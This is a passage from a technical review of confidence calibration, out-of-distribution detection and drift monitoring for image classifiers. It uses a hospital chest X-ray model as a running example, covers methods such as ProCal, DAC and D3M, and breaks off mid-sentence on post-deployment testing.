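The bias index is the remaining difference in accuracy, $\mathrm{acc}(B_H) - \mathrm{acc}(B_L)$. Among the hospital group's audited X-rays with a confidence of 0.80, accuracy was 0.88 on familiar ones and 0.72 on unfamiliar ones, so the bias index would be 0.16.

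A rank-sum test showed a difference with p < 0.05 for over 80% of the 504 models, and 72% were still significant after a Bonferroni correction for the number of tests. The bias index tended to be larger in more accurate models. Among the accurate ones, it was also larger in transformers, which process an image as patches that exchange information, than in convolutional networks, which slide small filters across it. Switching to a newer, more accurate classifier therefore wouldn't have removed the problem, at least among these models.

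These percentages show how widespread the bias is, but not how large. With 10,000 images in each set, an accuracy difference of little more than one percentage point is enough for a p-value below 0.05. A fifth of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images is only 10,000, and matching in both directions probably puts many images into the merged sets more than once. If the test counts those repeats as separate images, the p-values may also be somewhat too small. The 504 results aren't independent either, because the models share one set of test photographs. They show that the pattern doesn't depend on a particular architecture, but not that it holds for X-rays.

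The bias index is also a relative measure. A value of 0.16 could come from gaps of +0.08 and −0.08, as at the hospital, or from gaps of +0.18 and +0.02, where the model is underconfident on both groups but less so on unfamiliar images. The second case matters for recent models that are underconfident overall. One transformer, XCiT, did tend to be overconfident on the tenth of validation images with the lowest proximity and underconfident on the tenth with the highest, though it looked well calibrated on the whole set.

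Temperature scaling barely changed the bias index. With two classes, two X-rays with the same confidence have the same difference between their larger and smaller logit. Dividing the logits by $T$ keeps those differences equal, so the X-rays still share a confidence. Their accuracy doesn't change either, so a bias index of 0.16 stays at 0.16. With 1,000 classes, images that start with the same confidence can end up with slightly different confidences, but temperature scaling doesn't take proximity into account. The bias also remained after applying two more flexible methods that adjust the model's outputs without using distance.

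### Rare images in a familiar collection

Xiong and colleagues plotted confidence and accuracy against proximity and found that both fall as inputs move into sparser regions, but at different rates, so the gap between them changes. The network's outputs therefore already contain some information about unfamiliarity, and proximity adds part of what is missing.

They suggest overfitting as the cause. In low-proximity regions, accuracy was 31.67 percentage points lower on validation images than on training images, compared with 0.6 points lower in high-proximity regions. A network can memorize the label of an unusual training image without learning anything that helps it classify other unusual images. Training still rewards higher confidence on the memorized image, and some of that confidence may carry over to similar images on which the network is much less accurate. This fits Guo and colleagues'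 account of how large networks become overconfident, and adds a reason why overconfidence would be concentrated in sparse regions. The explanation is still a hypothesis, which could be tested directly by reducing the overfitting and checking whether the bias index also falls.

The pattern could also arise because low proximity partly measures the network's failure to recognize an image rather than a shortage of similar training examples. Training pulls the features just before the logits into clusters, roughly one per class. An image that the network doesn't recognize may land between clusters, far from its neighbours, even if such images are common in the training data. Proximity would still be just as useful for finding overconfidence, but collecting more images of the same kind might not fix it.

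Most importantly for a deployed model, none of these images came from a new condition. The validation photographs have the same origin as the training photographs, and a fifth of them count as "low proximity" only because the procedure always assigns a fifth to that group. The 504-model result therefore applies to sparse regions inside the familiar distribution. At the hospital group, the closest equivalent is an unusual X-ray taken on the home hospital's old scanner, such as one of a patient with a rare deformity. The result doesn't establish whether distance and overconfidence are related in the same way for a scanner the network has never encountered. The evidence on that comes mostly from attempts to correct the confidences.

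### ProCal: learning the correction from labelled images

If accuracy at a given confidence depends on proximity, developers can estimate that dependence from labelled images and adjust for it. Xiong and colleagues' method for this, ProCal, has one form for continuous input confidences and another for those that come in steps.

**Density-ratio calibration** is the form for continuous confidences. It splits the labelled validation images into those the model classified correctly and those it got wrong. For each set it estimates a smooth density over confidence and proximity, by placing a small bell-shaped bump at every image and adding the bumps up. Call these densities $f_{\text{right}}$ and $f_{\text{wrong}}$, and let $r$ be the number of wrong predictions divided by the number of right ones. By Bayes' rule, the corrected confidence of an image with confidence $\hat p$ and proximity $D$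 is

$$P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat p, D) = \frac{f_{\text{right}}(\hat p, D)}{f_{\text{right}}(\hat p, D) + r\, f_{\text{wrong}}(\hat p, D)}.$$

The audited X-rays illustrate this, with shares in place of densities. Of the 3,000 X-rays, the model got 2,400 right and 600 wrong, so $r = 600/2{,}400 = 0.25$. The unfamiliar group contains 720 of the right answers, a share of 0.30, and 280 of the wrong ones, a share of 0.467. The formula gives $0.30/(0.30 + 0.25 \times 0.467) = 0.72$, which matches the accuracy the radiologists measured for that group.

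**Bin-mean-shift**, the form for stepped confidences, is the correction by cells from the previous section. It adds a fraction of each cell's gap to the confidences in that cell. Xiong and colleagues prove that with two classes and enough data, adding the whole gap can't worsen the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. The score falls by the average squared gap over the cells. In the X-ray example, the squared gaps are 0.0064, 0 and 0.0064, so the score falls from 0.160 to about 0.156. Like the inequality between ECE and PIECE, this result holds for any variable used in place of proximity, so the case for using proximity has to come from experiments.

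On ImageNet, ProCal's results depended on the network and on the calibration method applied before it. After temperature scaling, ProCal reduced the ECE of a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, from 5.1% to 1.8% and its PIECE from 5.5% to 2.6%. A vision transformer (ViT) was already better calibrated and gained less, with PIECE falling from 2.1% to 1.8%. After histogram binning, which replaces every confidence in a bin with the bin's accuracy, ProCal made the same ViT worse, raising ECE from 4.7% to 6.9%. On a version of ImageNet with many rare classes, it left PIECE after temperature scaling at 3.8%. The number of neighbours mattered only moderately. Xiong and colleagues recommend 10 to 50, because beyond about 50 the neighbours include images that are no longer very similar.

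ImageNet-Sketch, a set of 50,000 drawings of the ImageNet classes, provides a test with a real change of images. Using a large vision transformer, Xiong and colleagues fitted each correction on photographs and applied it to the drawings. Isotonic regression, in the last row, replaces each confidence with the output of a fitted function that never decreases.

| Starting point | ECE (%) | ECE with ProCal (%) | PIECE (%) | PIECE with ProCal (%) |
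| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw confidence | 3.91 | 1.96 | 6.33 | 2.92 |
| Temperature scaling | 7.60 | 2.38 | 7.95 | 3.27 |
| Multi-class isotonic regression | 0.28 | 1.22 | 4.24 | 2.73 |

In the last row, isotonic regression made the model almost perfectly calibrated on drawings as measured by ECE, but PIECE shows that the average cell was still off by more than four percentage points. With about 333 images per cell, sampling noise alone would produce at most about 2.2 points, so much of that error is probably real. It doesn't appear in ECE because gaps of opposite sign cancelled. ProCal lowered PIECE but raised ECE, which can happen when a correction removes one of two offsetting errors.

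ProCal has an advantage on PIECE because its correction uses the same two variables as the metric. Its reductions in ECE, including several on drawings, are more convincing evidence that it helps.

### DAC: a temperature for each image

Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, built the same idea into temperature scaling. Their method, density-aware calibration (DAC), gives each image its own temperature, which rises with the image's distance from the training data. The corrected probabilities are

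$$\hat q(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z(x)}{S(x)}\right), \qquad S(x) = w_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} w_l\, s_l(x), \qquad w_1, \dots, w_L \ge 0.$$

Here $z(x)$ is the vector of logits and $s_l(x)$ is the distance from the image to its $k$-th nearest training image in the features of layer $l$. This distance is the nearest-neighbour score of Sun and colleagues, computed at several layers instead of only the last one before the logits. Developers choose the weights by minimizing the squared error of the predicted probabilities on ordinary validation images, so they need no examples of the conditions they expect to meet later. As with ordinary temperature scaling, accuracy stays the same.

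Suppose the hospital uses a single layer, with $w_0 = 0.1$ and $w_1 = 2$. A familiar X-ray at a distance of 0.3 gets a temperature of 0.7, and its confidence rises from 0.80 to 0.88. An unfamiliar one at a distance of 0.7 gets a temperature of 1.5, and its confidence falls from 0.80 to 0.72. DAC could correct both gaps in the audit, which no single temperature can do.

Tomani and colleagues tested DAC on clean images and on copies with 18 kinds of artificial damage at five strengths. They applied it before each of five existing calibration methods. The table shows the ECE for three of the five, averaged over the clean images and all kinds and strengths of damage. "Splines" fits a smooth curve relating confidence to accuracy, and DIA is a small network that transforms the logits without changing their order. The first number in each pair is without DAC and the second is with it.

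| Images and network | Uncalibrated (%) | Temperature scaling (%) | Splines (%) | DIA (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 19.27 | 4.96 → 4.49 | 6.27 → 4.74 | 6.39 → 4.61 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 19.05 | 6.25 → 5.66 | 7.57 → 5.69 | 9.82 → 6.33 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet121 | 19.26 | 5.21 → 4.59 | 6.60 → 4.42 | 7.81 → 6.60 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 16.44 | 11.37 → 10.66 | 10.40 → 9.74 | 9.24 → 8.47 |
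| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 34.41 | 11.54 → 6.49 | 10.76 → 7.45 | 14.62 → 10.26 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet121 | 23.83 | 8.80 → 8.77 | 9.73 → 9.15 | 11.02 → 15.01 |
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 10.50 | 4.47 → 3.48 | 5.56 → 3.63 | 7.17 → 3.64 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet169 | 13.28 | 6.59 → 4.81 | 7.12 → 4.60 | 8.44 → 6.31 |
| ImageNet, Xception | 30.49 | 8.81 → 8.79 | 10.80 → 8.49 | 9.83 → 8.99 |
| ImageNet, BiT-M | 11.71 | 7.17 → 4.40 | 6.62 → 3.76 | 7.45 → 5.51 |
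| ImageNet, ResNeXt-WSL | 15.44 | 8.03 → 7.32 | 6.16 → 3.90 | 8.32 → 6.32 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | 3.78 | 4.23 → 3.80 | 3.93 → 3.56 | 5.85 → 5.52 |

Across all five methods, adding DAC lowered ECE in 59 of 60 comparisons. The exception was DenseNet121 on CIFAR-100 with DIA, where ECE rose from 11.02% to 15.01%. In two other cases, both with temperature scaling, DAC changed ECE by no more than 0.03 points. ViT-B, a vision transformer, had an uncalibrated ECE of only 3.78%, which left little room for improvement. Temperature scaling with DAC gave 3.80%, and the best combination, DAC with an extended form of temperature scaling, gave 3.34%.

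DAC learned its weights from undamaged images and still improved calibration on damaged ones. This supports extending the argument from sparse regions inside the familiar distribution to images outside it, at least for noise, blur and similar damage. The fit also gave more weight to a few hidden layers and never much to the logits, which supports the claim that distance in the features provides information the outputs lack.

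The benefit was much smaller on photographs of objects from 200 classes that ImageNet doesn't contain. Any class the model predicts for these photographs is wrong, so its confidence should be very low. For a DenseNet169 with temperature scaling, the share of pairs in which the image from a known class had higher confidence than the one from an unknown class rose only from 84.9% to 85.5%.

The condition that $w_1, \dots, w_L$ can't be negative builds the optimistic view into DAC. Between two images with the same logits, DAC can never give the more distant one higher confidence. Tomani and colleagues justify this by arguing that negative weights would assign high confidence to outliers. The condition makes sense if the model is overconfident on distant images. But if a hospital's model were underconfident on unfamiliar X-rays and overconfident on familiar ones, the correct weight would be negative.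 DAC could at best set it to zero, which would leave one temperature for all images. ProCal doesn't need this assumption because it learns from labelled images whether to raise or lower confidence at each proximity. However, it has little to learn from at distances with hardly any labelled images, whereas DAC's formula extends to any distance.

### Distances from a separate network

ProCal and DAC measure distance in the classifier's own features. Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025), in *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, instead took features from separate networks, which makes it less likely that distance only reflects the classifier's failure to recognize an image. Their method, embedding density, accepts a prediction if at least $N$ training images lie within a distance $L$ of the new image, and rejects it otherwise. They chose $N$ and $L$ on labelled images from ImageNet-V2, a newer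 collection with the same classes as ImageNet.

Stricter settings accept fewer predictions, and the accepted ones should be right more often. The gain measures how far accuracy rose above its starting value as the share of accepted images fell from 100% to 10%. A gain of 0 means no improvement, and a gain of 1 would mean that every accepted prediction was right.

DeiT-Base, a vision transformer, has an accuracy of 69.6% on the held-out part of ImageNet-V2. For this model, the gain was 0.45 with features from DINO-V2, a network trained without labels on 142 million images, and 0.19 with features from MobileNet-V2, a small network trained only on ImageNet. Kazanskii and Kasianov compared networks with feature vectors of the same length and attribute most of DINO-V2's advantage over its predecessor to its broader training data. A hospital could get quite different results from the same distance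 formula, depending on which network supplies the features.

On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, DeiT-Base's accuracy was 26.9%. The gain fell to 0.21, with a standard deviation of 0.15 across three groups of classes, so embedding density helped less, and less consistently, where the images had changed most.

A result on ImageNet-V2 fits the finding about sparse regions inside a familiar collection. As an OOD score, embedding density barely distinguished ImageNet-V2 from ImageNet. Given one image from each, it ranked them correctly 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The same kind of distance still separated many right answers from wrong ones. A hospital that discarded an OOD score because it couldn't distinguish two sites might lose information about errors at both.

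But this is evidence about accuracy, not calibration. Rejecting unfamiliar images would raise accuracy even for a perfectly calibrated classifier, which would be less accurate on those images and correspondingly less confident. The accuracy curves in the main text don't include a filter that rejects the least confident predictions, so they don't show how much information embedding density adds beyond the classifier's confidence. The matched comparison across 504 models is better evidence on that point, though it is older and uses the classifier's own features.

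### How far an image lies, and where

A single distance can't separate two kinds of image that are equally far from the training data. *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance* (Barbera, Perini and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model assigns 0.60 to one class in two regions of equal density, but the true frequency is 0.55 in one region and 0.65 in the other. A correction that uses only confidence and density must treat the regions alike, so if they are equally large, it returns 0.60 for both and leaves both errors in place.

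The hospital group has the same problem. The model's accuracy was 0.62 on the half of the group's unfamiliar X-rays that came from the portable scanner and 0.82 on the other half. Density-ratio calibration sets the confidence for all of them to 0.72. The model is still overconfident on the portable-scanner X-rays, with a gap of −0.10, and it is more underconfident on the others, where the gap grows from +0.02 to +0.10.

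Barbera and colleagues therefore compare each prediction with the labels of the images around it. Let $y_j$ be a vector with a 1 for the true class of image $j$ and 0 elsewhere, and let $W_j(x_i)$ be a weight that is larger the closer image $j$ lies to image $x_i$. The local class frequencies are

$$\hat\theta(x_i) = \frac{\sum_j W_j(x_i)\, y_j}{\sum_j W_j(x_i)},$$

and a model is locally calibrated with tolerance $\varepsilon$ if its probabilities $\hat{\mathbf p}_i$ satisfy $\lVert \hat{\mathbf p}_i - \hat\theta(x_i) \rVert_1 \le \varepsilon$ for every image. If the model gives an X-ray a probability of 0.80 for "diseased" and 70% of its weighted neighbours are diseased, the difference is 0.10 for each of the two classes, or 0.20 in total.

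To bring a model closer to this condition, they train a small extra network on top of the classifier. It produces new logits and new, shorter feature vectors. One part of its loss is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the new probabilities $P$ and the local class frequencies $Q$:

$$d(P, Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M)}, \qquad M = \tfrac12 (P + Q).$$

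The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly one distribution approximates another, and is zero only when $P$ and $Q$ are identical. The other part of the loss trains the network to produce features that place an image near others of its own class, so that the local frequencies become informative. Unlike ProCal and DAC, the trained network does not need to search for each new image's neighbours.

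Barbera and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TissueMNIST, a medical collection with eight classes. It had the lowest average local error on all three, with 0.0144 on TissueMNIST against 0.0165 for the next best method. It didn't always improve the overall ECE. Dirichlet calibration, which adjusts all class probabilities together without using neighbours, had a lower ECE on CIFAR-10 (0.37% against 0.48%) and on TissueMNIST. The test images always came from the same collection as the training images, so the results don't show how well the method would work on images from a new scanner.

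They also prove a link to proximity bias. Take two groups of images, $S_1$ and $S_2$, in the same range of predicted probabilities but at different proximities. If the model is locally calibrated with tolerance $\varepsilon$, then with high probability

$$\lVert \mathrm{freq}(S_1) - \mathrm{freq}(S_2) \rVert_1 \;\le\; 2\varepsilon + \lVert \mathrm{conf}(S_1) - \mathrm{conf}(S_2) \rVert_1 + \text{sampling error},$$

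where $\mathrm{freq}$ is the vector of class frequencies in a group and $\mathrm{conf}$ is its average vector of predicted probabilities. The reasoning is short. Predictions in each group are within $\varepsilon$ of the local frequencies, so if the average predictions of the two groups agree, their class frequencies can't differ by more than $2\varepsilon$, apart from sampling error.

However, the tolerance has to hold for every image, and in the experiments the new network's largest local error was about 0.70 on CIFAR-100 and 0.73 on TissueMNIST. Some of that error may be noise from neighbourhoods with few images. But a tolerance of 0.7 would allow class frequencies to differ by 1.4 on a scale with a maximum of 2, so the guarantee is probably too loose to rule out proximity bias in these networks.

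## The case that unfamiliarity is a poor stand-in for failure

ProCal and DAC use distance to adjust a model's confidence. Runtime monitors, which screen predictions while a model is in use, often reject every image whose OOD score exceeds a threshold. Critics argue that unfamiliar images and wrong predictions overlap too little to use one as a proxy for the other. They object similarly to drift signals, which can trigger alarms when the classifier works as well as ever. If they are right, a hospital that watches for unfamiliar X-rays will spend its time on ones the model classifies correctly, while most errors occur on familiar ones.

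### Familiar errors and unfamiliar successes

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, separate two tasks that researchers often treat as one. OOD detection looks for images that don't come from the training distribution. Out-of-model-scope detection looks for images outside the model's scope, which is the set of images it classifies correctly:

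$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's answer and $\Omega(x)$ the true class. The scope depends on the model, so a better classifier has a larger one, while the training distribution stays the same whichever classifier the hospital trains on it. Even an OOD detector that never confuses familiar and unfamiliar images makes two kinds of mistake about the scope:

| | Classifier is right | Classifier is wrong |
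| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar image | Accepts a good prediction | Accepts an error, which costs safety |
| Unfamiliar image | Rejects a good prediction, which costs availability | Rejects an error |

If the monitor rejects X-rays because they come from a new scanner, even though the classifier labels them accurately, radiologists have to read them unaided for no benefit. These rejections lower the system's availability, an engineering term for how often a system is ready to do its job.

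It's also unclear how much an image must differ from the training data to count as unfamiliar. Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test photographs by increasing factors, and the accuracy of a ResNet-34 fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. The mildly brightened photographs differ from the training images, but the network still classifies four out of five correctly. The images alone don't determine which of these sets a detector should reject.

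To see how much this matters, the team simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the known origin of each image. They paired each of three familiar collections with nine unfamiliar sets and tested two networks, for 54 scenarios. When the unfamiliar images came from new classes, every prediction on them was wrong by definition, so the detector never rejected a correct one. It still missed errors on familiar images, and in the median scenario it caught less than 93% of all errors. When the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened, pixelated or deliberately altered to fool the network, it caught a smaller share of all errors and also rejected many correct predictions.

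These percentages depend on how many unfamiliar images the test contains, and a hospital may see far fewer. Suppose the hospital group reads 10,000 X-rays a month, of which 200 come from a new scanner. The classifier is wrong on 10% of the ordinary X-rays and 40% of those from the new scanner, which makes 980 and 80 errors. A perfect OOD detector would flag all 200 X-rays from the new scanner, catching 80 of the 1,060 errors (7.5%) and rejecting 120 correct predictions.

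Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors across the 54 scenarios. Outside-the-Box, which rejects images whose features fall outside boxes drawn around the training features, clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it showed no such advantage when they scored the monitors on OOD detection. So a hospital can't pick the best monitor for errors from a published OOD ranking. They also found that a simple change, leaving misclassified training images out when fitting the boxes, raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77% with almost no loss of precision.

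### Scoring an indicator by the classifier's mistakes

A method meant to catch a classifier's errors should be tested on how well it catches them. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue that several research communities claim this purpose but test something else. OOD detection studies usually test only on images from new classes, which leaves out changes such as a new scanner or patient group, where the classes stay the same. The usual test also rewards a score for accepting familiar images, even those the classifier gets wrong.

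They recommend the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). To compute it, predictions are ranked from most to least trusted, and the error rate is averaged over the top one, the top two, and so on until all are included. Lower is better. For example, a classifier might get one of four X-rays wrong. If the error is ranked third, the four error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC is 0.146. If it is ranked last, they are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and the AURC is 0.063. Because only the ranking matters, AURC can compare any scores that rank predictions.

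The benchmark covered photographs, wildlife images, house numbers and tissue slides, each with familiar test images and several kinds of shift. No method from the literature beat plain softmax confidence across the whole range. The results for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, given as AURC multiplied by 1,000, show this pattern.

| Test images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
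| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| Corrupted (noise, blur and similar) | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| New subclasses of known classes | 70.0 | 158 |
| New classes, from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| New classes, from Tiny ImageNet | 255 | 222 |
| New classes, house numbers | 456 | 470 |

Distance did better on two of the three sets of new classes, which is the situation its inventors usually test. It did worse wherever the classifier could still be right. The upper rows are the relevant ones for the hospital group, because images from its new scanners and patients mostly belong to the same two classes.

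This is strong evidence against replacing confidence with distance, but weaker evidence against using them together, because the benchmark ranks by one score at a time. Xiong and colleagues held confidence fixed and found that accuracy still varied with proximity in most of their 504 models. So confidence may be the best single score for ranking errors and still lack some information that distance contains.

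A good ranking doesn't require calibrated confidences. If a model's confidences all lie between 0.90 and 1.00, subtracting 0.20 from each leaves the ranking and the AURC unchanged but shifts the calibration gap by 0.20. Jaeger and colleagues recommend treating calibration as an independent task.

Their benchmark also revealed a problem with logged confidences. At the usual 32-bit precision, the softmax rounds many very high confidences to exactly 1, which erases their order. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, the share of pairs in which the correct prediction ranked above the wrong one fell from 94.9% at 64-bit precision to 85.9%. The rounding hardly affects a calibration gap, but it makes confidence worse at ranking predictions, so an OOD score compared with it could look more useful than it is. Converting the logits to 64 bits before the softmax mostly avoids this.

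### Changes that features and logits can't show

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) base their criticism on the fact that a score can only reflect its inputs. Training rewards a classifier for learning features that separate the known classes, and does not reward it for learning any others. If two images $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same features, $h(x_1) = h(x_2)$, then they have the same distances to the training features. The logits are computed from those features, so the two images also have the same confidence and energy, as well as the same value for any other score computed from the features.

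In one experiment, the team trained a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on only three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and then tested it on images of dogs. The network's features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, presumably because the features that separate cats from trucks also separate dogs from trucks. The Mahalanobis distance ranked a dog as less familiar than an image from the training classes in 53.7% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A person could easily see that the training set contained no dogs, but training had not required the network to learn the difference between dogs and cats.

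Researchers tested whether a better distance formula would help by fitting a linear classifier directly on features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which no deployed detector could do. For four networks trained on ImageNet, even this "oracle" could not fully separate the two groups on the harder collections. Indistinguishable features still caused an error of more than 5 percentage points in a much larger network pretrained on internet-scale data.

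Even when the features contain the difference, it can be hard to use, because a distance adds up deviations in many directions and most have nothing to do with the shift. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions that best distinguished a particular unfamiliar collection, detection with the Mahalanobis distance improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the 32 directions that worked best for one collection made detection worse on others. The hospital would have to know how the next scanner changes images before it could choose the right directions.

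Scores computed from the logits are also imperfect measures of unfamiliarity, because a classifier can be unsure which known class fits a familiar image. A photograph with both a dog and a ball in it can leave an ImageNet classifier undecided, although such photographs are common in its training data. Conversely, a strange image can land far from every decision boundary and get a confident answer. Across 14 networks, thresholds on scores such as confidence and energy that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

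Li and colleagues' conclusion that the whole approach is misconceived goes further than their experiments support. Their oracle was linear and used only the last layer before the logits. The missing information might still be in earlier layers, which DAC also uses, or in a separate network of the kind Kazanskii and Kasianov used. The dog example does show that an ordinary network can have a nearly total blind spot that can't be detected from its results on familiar test data.

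How much a blind spot matters depends on what changed. If a new scanner adds grain, but the classifier computes the same features for a grainy X-ray as for a clean one of the same patient, its answer and confidence also stay the same. Missing the grain then does no harm. But if a new lung disease appears and its X-rays have the same features as those of healthy lungs, the classifier answers "no finding" with its usual confidence and is wrong every time. The model is badly overconfident on these X-rays, yet every score computed from these features rates them as familiar.

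One proposed remedy, outlier exposure, trains the classifier to give low-confidence predictions on a chosen set of unfamiliar images. In a test by Li and colleagues, it improved the detection of most new classes but cut accuracy by over 10% on images of known classes that had changed in appearance. The hospital's classifier would be better at detecting new classes but worse at reading X-rays from a new scanner.

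### Benign and harmful drift

The same argument applies to a stream of images. A drift is harmful if it worsens the model's performance by more than the hospital will accept, and benign otherwise. A two-sample test doesn't distinguish harmful drift from benign drift. If the hospital group opens a clinic for students, its patients will be younger on average and the test may well flag the change, even though young lungs could be easier to classify.

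In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) analyzed 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada, before and after COVID-19 emerged. They monitored a classifier for 14 findings with a drift test that combined features from an autoencoder with the classifier's outputs. The test detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, both with a delay, but the classifier's average AUROC, the share of diseased–healthy pairs that it ranks correctly, barely changed.

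Kore and colleagues then changed the patient mix artificially, comparing sets of 4,000 X-rays. The test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but needed a 30% increase to detect a change in patients over 65, and they could not explain the difference. With 4,000 X-rays, a 40% increase in male patients gave a p-value below 0.05, but with 500 X-rays the p-value never fell below 0.1 for any increase they tried. Whether the test detects a change therefore depends on who the new patients are and how many X-rays the hospital collects, and neither has a fixed relation to harm.

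Kore and colleagues read their results as a reason to monitor drift, since performance figures alone would have missed a clinically obvious change. A critic can object that an alarm raised while performance is stable is a false alarm for anyone who cares only about performance. But stable AUROC is poor evidence that the drift did not harm calibration, because AUROC depends only on ranking and doesn't change under pure label shift. In the earlier screening clinic example, where disease was much rarer, the classifier would have kept exactly the same AUROC while its calibration gap on "diseased" answers went to −0.49.

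A newer study, *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026), tests directly whether alarms respond to harm. It uses the fact that many changes in the features don't affect the output of a classifier's last layer. For example, if a model has two features and one logit, $z = h_1 - h_2$, adding 5 to both features moves every image a long way in feature space but leaves $z$ unchanged. The X-ray classifiers in the study have 1,024 features and far fewer outputs, so the features can move in over 1,000 independent directions without affecting the answers.

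The team shifted the features along such a direction by three different amounts in each of two classifiers. A drift test on the features raised an alarm in all six cases, while a test on the logits raised none. The predictions stayed the same to about thirteen decimal places. The alarms were statistically correct because the features had changed, but the change was irrelevant to the classifier.

The shift was artificial, so the team also altered the images in 30 ways, including blur, noise, rotation and changes of contrast. The feature test flagged 97% of these cases and the logit test 52%. The team then tried to predict how much each alteration would worsen the Brier score, testing the prediction rule on held-out kinds of alteration and a held-out classifier. Neither feature signal predicted this better than guessing the average. Three output signals did, and the best was the change in mean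 probability. A feature signal ranked best for predicting losses in AUROC and in F1, a score that depends on a fixed decision threshold.

So the same drift can be harmful by one measure and benign by another, and the most useful signal depends on which measure the hospital cares about. Both classifiers fell short of the minimum AUROC of 0.75 that the team had set in advance, so the study tests monitoring signals but doesn't show what would happen with a good clinical model.

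### Monitoring disagreement instead of distance

Another response is to look for a signal that reacts only to harmful drift. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose disagreement-driven deterioration monitoring (D3M). Several classifiers can fit the same training images equally well. Where those images pin down the answer, the classifiers should mostly agree on it, even if the new images look somewhat different. Where the classifiers disagree, the training data left the answer open, and the deployed model is more likely to be wrong. The method works as follows:

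1. Train a classifier whose last layer gives a probability distribution over the logits of each image instead of a single set of logits. The model's answer is the class with the highest average probability.
2. Draw $m$ held-out familiar images at random. For each, draw one set of logits, apply the softmax with a temperature $\tau$, and draw a class from the resulting probabilities. Compute the share of images for which this class differs from the model's answer.
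3. Repeat the draw $K$ times on the same images and keep the largest share,
$$\phi = \max_{k \le K} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\{\hat y_i^{(k)} \neq \bar y_i\},$$
where $\bar y_i$ is the model's answer for image $i$ and $\hat y_i^{(k)}$ the class from draw $k$.
4. Do this for many batches of familiar images, and store the values of $\phi$. The training images are no longer needed.
5. In use, compute $\phi$ for a batch of $m$ new images, and raise an alarm if it reaches the $1-\alpha$ quantile of the stored values.

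If nothing has changed, a new batch should set off the alarm with probability about $\alpha$. Nguyen and colleagues also prove, under assumptions about the shift and the true labels, that the method detects harmful shifts given enough images and resists false alarms from benign ones. On the project's web page, they add that disagreement has the required property if the deterioration comes from covariate shift. The hospital's revised reading rules do not meet that condition.

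The table shows how often four monitors detected a shift known to reduce accuracy, with $\alpha = 0.10$ and batches of 10 or 50 images. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer collection with the CIFAR-10 classes, and Camelyon17 has tissue slides from hospitals with different stains and equipment. Detectron is an earlier method that needs the training images to fine-tune networks to disagree.

| Monitor | CIFAR-10.1, 10 images | CIFAR-10.1, 50 images | Camelyon17, 10 images | Camelyon17, 50 images |
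| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| Test on the classifier's outputs | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.87 |
| Detectron | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| D3M | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

On CIFAR-10.1, the distance monitor raised alarms less often than the 10% rate expected by chance, even though accuracy had fallen. Both disagreement methods did far better. D3M's results varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.20 for 10 slides from Camelyon17.

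All the image tests used harmful shifts. To test whether D3M avoids false alarms under benign drift, Nguyen and colleagues used tabular hospital records. They trained a model on data from before 2018 to predict deaths within 14 days, then applied it to each later half-year of data. The model's performance barely fell. Several distance-based monitors still raised many alarms, while D3M raised few, as a hospital would want. This has yet to be shown for images.

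The steps also show that D3M is close to a test of confidence. With $\tau = 1$, the chance that the drawn class differs from the model's answer is, on average, one minus the confidence. So if 50 familiar X-rays have a mean confidence of 0.90, the expected disagreement is about 0.10 in a single draw and somewhat higher in the largest of $K$ draws. If mean confidence drops to 0.80 in a new week, the expected disagreement doubles. The alarm may then sound even if accuracy dropped by the same amount and the calibration gap stayed at zero. If accuracy collapses while confidence stays at 0.90, as with the new lung disease, the disagreement does not change. D3M can therefore warn of a loss of accuracy that the model's own uncertainty reflects, but not of overconfidence, where the uncertainty is too low to reflect the loss.

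### Testing for harm separately

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* proposes keeping the detection of change and the detection of harm apart. It cites a review which found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. It calls for formal tests with known error rates in place of occasional manual checks. One test asks whether the data have changed. Another asks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance $\tau$, which here is a margin chosen on clinical grounds and has nothing to do with temperature:

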